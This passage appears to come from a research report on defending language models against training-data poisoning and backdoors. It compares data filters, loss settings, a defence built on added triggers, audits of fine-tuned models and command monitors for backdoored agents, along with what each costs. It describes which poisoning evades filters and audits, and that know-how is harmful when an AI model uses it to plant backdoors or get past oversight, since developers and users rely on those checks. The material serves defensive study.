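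The result also depended on when the team measured the errors. After six training passes instead of two, they would have had to remove 53.2% of the data to eliminate half of the poison, because by then the model had learned the false labels too. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 22.4%. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't easily tell when to measure.

Fluent poison that fits its instructions is even harder to filter out. Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 of their poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tested three methods for detecting unusual text. They applied each method to the instructions, the responses and the two together, and set it to flag 2% of the examples, roughly the true share of poison, which a real developer wouldn't know. Most of the combinations caught no poison, whereas flagging 2% at random would catch about two poisoned examples on average.

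Some filters do much better on other kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for datasets that combine images and text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught 98.4% of the poison on average, and never less than 90.0%, while wrongly removing 5.4% of the clean examples. Three competing filters caught between 7.4% and 46.9% on average. At a 98.4% catch rate, an attacker would have to submit about 60 times as many examples as with no filter for the same number to survive. But image datasets let a filter check whether a picture matches its text, so this result is weak evidence about instruction data. The web filters that Graf and colleagues measured also removed most planted text, but they discarded most of the other pages too, which few developers could accept with instruction data.

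### Training methods that weaken poison

Developers can also change how much a model learns from each poisoned example. One way is to calculate the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, on the instructions as well as the responses. This more than halved the average attack success rate in Sun and colleagues' PoisonForge experiments, but the effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Loss on responses only | Loss on all tokens |
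|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% |
| Average | 38.6% | 17.7% |

In the Qwen model, seven of the 16 configurations stopped working altogether. The team says this is because the poisoned responses have less influence when much of each update goes into predicting instructions, which don't contain the planted word. The change should need little extra computing, because the model has to process the instructions either way. However, the comparison covers only attack success, so the effect on legitimate learning is unknown. The same setting also helps Furukawa and Oprea's data-recovery attack.

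In PoisonForge, updating every parameter instead of training a small add-on looked like an even stronger defence, though a lower learning rate might have explained the result. Later experiments suggest that the lower rate provided much of the protection. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) updated every parameter in 72 poisoned Llama models at different learning rates. The attack succeeded at least 60% of the time in 16 of them, all trained at the higher rate.

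Slower or shorter training can weaken a poisoning attack, but it also makes the model less accurate. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the model learned its legitimate tasks faster than the poison, so stopping after two passes through the data greatly weakened the attack and lowered accuracy on ordinary examples by only 4.5%. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth weakened the attack slightly less and lowered accuracy by 8.0%. A developer who used either method would lose this accuracy even if the data contained no poison.

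Souly and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo come closer to measuring the attacker's effort. At the lowest learning rate they tried, the attack required only 70 more poisoned examples than at the highest. That difference would matter mainly if each example were hard to get into the training data.

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps therefore lowers the rate about as much as going from 10 to 100, so each further reduction takes much more training. How quickly the rate fell also depended on how the team had mixed the poison into the data, although every mixture had initially produced a nearly perfect backdoor.

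Clean fine-tuning worked better and eventually removed almost all of the backdoor from Llama. Many developers fine-tune their models anyway, so they may get some of this protection without extra work. They can't count on it, however, because Lai and colleagues found that clean reinforcement learning sometimes strengthens a planted behaviour.

### Training against a backdoor on purpose

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tests a defence in which the developer adds harmless backdoors to the model. The developer chooses four triggers, pairs each with a string of random words, and puts each pair into 1% of the training data. The model learns these backdoors along with any that an attacker has planted. The aim is for the model to treat all the triggers as one kind of signal, which the developer can then train it to ignore.

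That second round of training uses 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check. For each instruction *x* with a good response *y*, the developer makes a copy *x*′ that contains one of the added triggers, with the random words *y*′ as its response. Training then minimises:

loss = CE(*x*, *y*) − *λ* log *σ*(*π*(*y* | *x*′) / *π*(*y*′ | *x*′))

The CE term is the ordinary error in predicting the good response. *π* is the probability the model gives to a response, *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *λ*, set to 0.1, controls the weight of the second term. The loss falls as the model gives the good response more probability relative to the random words, despite the trigger. The developer does not need to know the attacker's trigger for any of this.

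Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of a dataset of 52,000 instructions in eight ways, combining four kinds of trigger with insulting answers or refusals. Their main results cover two models:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | Accuracy if trained on clean data | Accuracy with poison and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 83.5% to 96.3% | 0% to 3.7% | 57.8% | 48.2% to 55.0% |
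| Qwen3-8B | 35.8% to 88.5% | 0% to 1.8% | 90.4% | 76.6% to 88.9% |

The defence depended on the added triggers. When the team fine-tuned the poisoned Llama model on the 128 clean examples alone, three of the four attacks that produced insults still worked more than 80% of the time.

The defended models were 1.5 to 13.8 percentage points less accurate than models trained on clean data. The poison may have caused part of this loss, since it made up a fifth of the training data. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by using the defence on a clean dataset as a precaution.

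The defence also depended on the number of added triggers. In a smaller Qwen model, adding four triggers reduced the success rate of every insult attack to 0.5% or less, but with six, the rates ranged from 38.5% to 97.2%. Kim and Lee suggest that too much variety teaches the model to react to anything unusual. A developer who didn't know whether an attack had taken place would struggle to tell a good setting from a bad one.

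Kim and Lee used about 10,400 poisoned examples in this experiment, far more than the tens or hundreds that worked in other studies. A defence might do better or worse against those smaller numbers. They also kept the poisoning rate the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how many more examples an attacker would need when the triggers are added. Testing a range of poison counts with and without the added triggers would show this.

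### Auditing a finished model

People who download a fine-tuned model usually can't inspect its training data or change how its developer trained it, but they can compare it with the original model. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea built an audit for planted behaviours like those in PoisonForge, which depend on the task instead of a separate trigger.

The audit starts with a list of 141 writing tasks. It gives both models the same text for each task and compares their probabilities for the next token. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

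*D* = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

Here *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities, *m* is their average, and KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. *D* is zero when the models agree exactly. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so a high score doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model. The audit takes the three tasks with the highest average scores and collects 90 responses to each from both models. It raises an alarm if a word or short phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses but in none of the original's.

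The team tested the audit on 108 Llama-based and 108 Qwen-based models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit flagged the model and identified the right task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. It did better when the attack worked well, succeeding on 45 of the 53 Llama models that showed the planted behaviour at least 60% of the time.

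A language model can write extra poisoned examples cheaply, but in this test they made the poisoning easier to detect. When the team specified which task to examine, the audit detected 15 of the 36 Llama models with ten poisoned examples, 24 of those with 30 and 25 of those with 50.

The audit raised few false alarms, flagging one of 30 clean models and one or two of another 48, depending on the random seed. The true rate is uncertain with so few clean models, but a rate of one in 30 would give a public hub about 3,300 false alarms for every 100,000 clean models. Checking only the top three tasks helped keep the rate low. When the team checked all 141, the audit flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because it had many more chances to find a harmless phrase that the model had picked up in training.

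The auditor needs the original model and the probabilities of each model's five most likely next tokens, which some commercial services provide. The list of tasks must also include the one the attacker chose. When the team removed that task from the list, the audit missed 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models.

Audits for one kind of poison may miss another. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea also ran a scanner, published in February 2026, that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. Of the models it scanned, it flagged two of the four that had a trigger and none of the 18 whose behaviour depended on the task.

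Pallakonda and colleagues tried three other checks on their agents with a hidden command. One ran the model on ordinary requests with the randomness of its output set very high. At the highest setting, the poisoned agents issued the harmful command on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests without the trigger, while the clean agents never did in 12,000 trials. The check requires the model's parameters and a way to recognise a harmful command, and in the experiment the team already knew what to look for.

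The team also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model's parameters from the original. The poisoned models moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as clean ones trained the same way. An auditor making this comparison has to know the training method and train a clean model with it, which a large hub might manage but an ordinary user could not. Standard tests of safety and factual accuracy did not distinguish the poisoned agents from the clean ones.

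### Checking an agent's commands

A user can also check each command an agent issues before it runs, which requires no access to the agent's parameters or training data. In Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor, a small classifier with 66 million parameters rates every command in about four milliseconds. Those it rates as critical go to a larger language model, which checks the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies the command.

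The recommended version caught every harmful command among 10,007 and wrongly blocked 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every harmful command, but with 16.35% false alarms. The larger model reduced false alarms but delayed commands by an average of 520 milliseconds. The delay would probably be shorter in normal use, because the test included many more harmful commands than an ordinary user would encounter, and all of them went to the larger model. A commercial model in the same role cut false alarms to 0.67% but took almost four times as long.

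The perfect detection rate is much weaker evidence than the size of the test suggests, because the test used only one harmful command, placed in many different conversations. A defence that can detect that command will catch it nearly every time, so the result doesn't show how many other commands it would detect.

If the monitor could recognise only half of all kinds of harmful command, it would still have an even chance of recognising the one in this test. It would have about a 0.1% chance of recognising all of ten unrelated kinds, so a test with ten would be far more convincing. The classifier's training data did not include the harmful command, which gives some reason for optimism. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that the detection rate measures consistency on one command. The false-alarm rate is better evidence because the legitimate commands were varied.

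A monitor like this can block the effect of a successful backdoor, but it doesn't change how many poisoned examples an attacker needs or how many reach training. It applies only to agents that issue commands, so it would not stop a chatbot from recommending a certain brand.

### Who pays for protection

The costs fall on different people, and the studies measure them in different units:

| Defence | Who pays | Measured cost | Effect on the attack |
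|---|---|---|---|
| Removing badly predicted examples | Developer | 6.3% of the data and 3.0% of accuracy | Removed half of 100 poisoned examples |
| Loss on all tokens | Developer | Effect on accuracy not measured | Average success with ten examples fell from 38.6% to 17.7% |
| Stopping after two passes | Developer and users | 4.5% of accuracy | Success with 100 examples fell from 92.8% to 21.4% |
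| Added triggers | Developer and users | 128 checked examples and some accuracy | Success with about 10,400 examples fell below 4% |
| Comparing a model with its original | Hub, buyer or developer | About seven GPU minutes to collect the suspect model's responses | Named the right task for 117 of 216 poisoned models |
| Checking an agent's commands | User | 520 milliseconds per command and 1.73% false alarms | Blocked every copy of one harmful command |

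An attacker spends resources on an attack once, but developers and users have to spend time and computing power on protection whether or not anyone attacks them. A few GPU minutes per audit is little for one company but adds up for a hub with millions of models. The half-second delay recurs with every command.

These studies measure computing time, lost data and lost accuracy, but not the cost of paying people to check training examples. At one minute per example, one person working full time would need more than 15,000 hours, or about eight years, to read all of Tülu 3, and about 75 years to read Amazon's dataset. Even then, the reader might see nothing wrong with a clean-label poison. Checking a small trusted set, such as Kim and Lee's 128 examples, would take about two hours at the same speed.

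Enforcing records of where data came from can also mean discarding much of the data. In the image dataset that Carlini and colleagues checked, a developer who accepted only exact copies of the original files would have lost more than half of the images still online. Text datasets stored as complete files avoid this problem, because every user can download an identical copy.

Retraining takes far less computing when the poison entered during fine-tuning than when it entered during pretraining. One of Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took about 30 minutes on a single high-end GPU, so a developer who found poison in a small fine-tuning dataset could remove it and retrain the same day. A company that found poison in its pretraining data would have a strong reason to try countering it with further training before starting again.

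None of these defences identifies the attacker. The audit in *Localize-and-Detect* can sometimes help, because it lists words and phrases that the model seems to have learned. For 25 of the 72 Llama models with a fixed planted word or sentence, the complete audit listed the exact text. A developer could search the training data for that text and, with good records, find who contributed the matching examples. Without such records, the developer could still delete the poison, but the attacker could try again at little personal risk.
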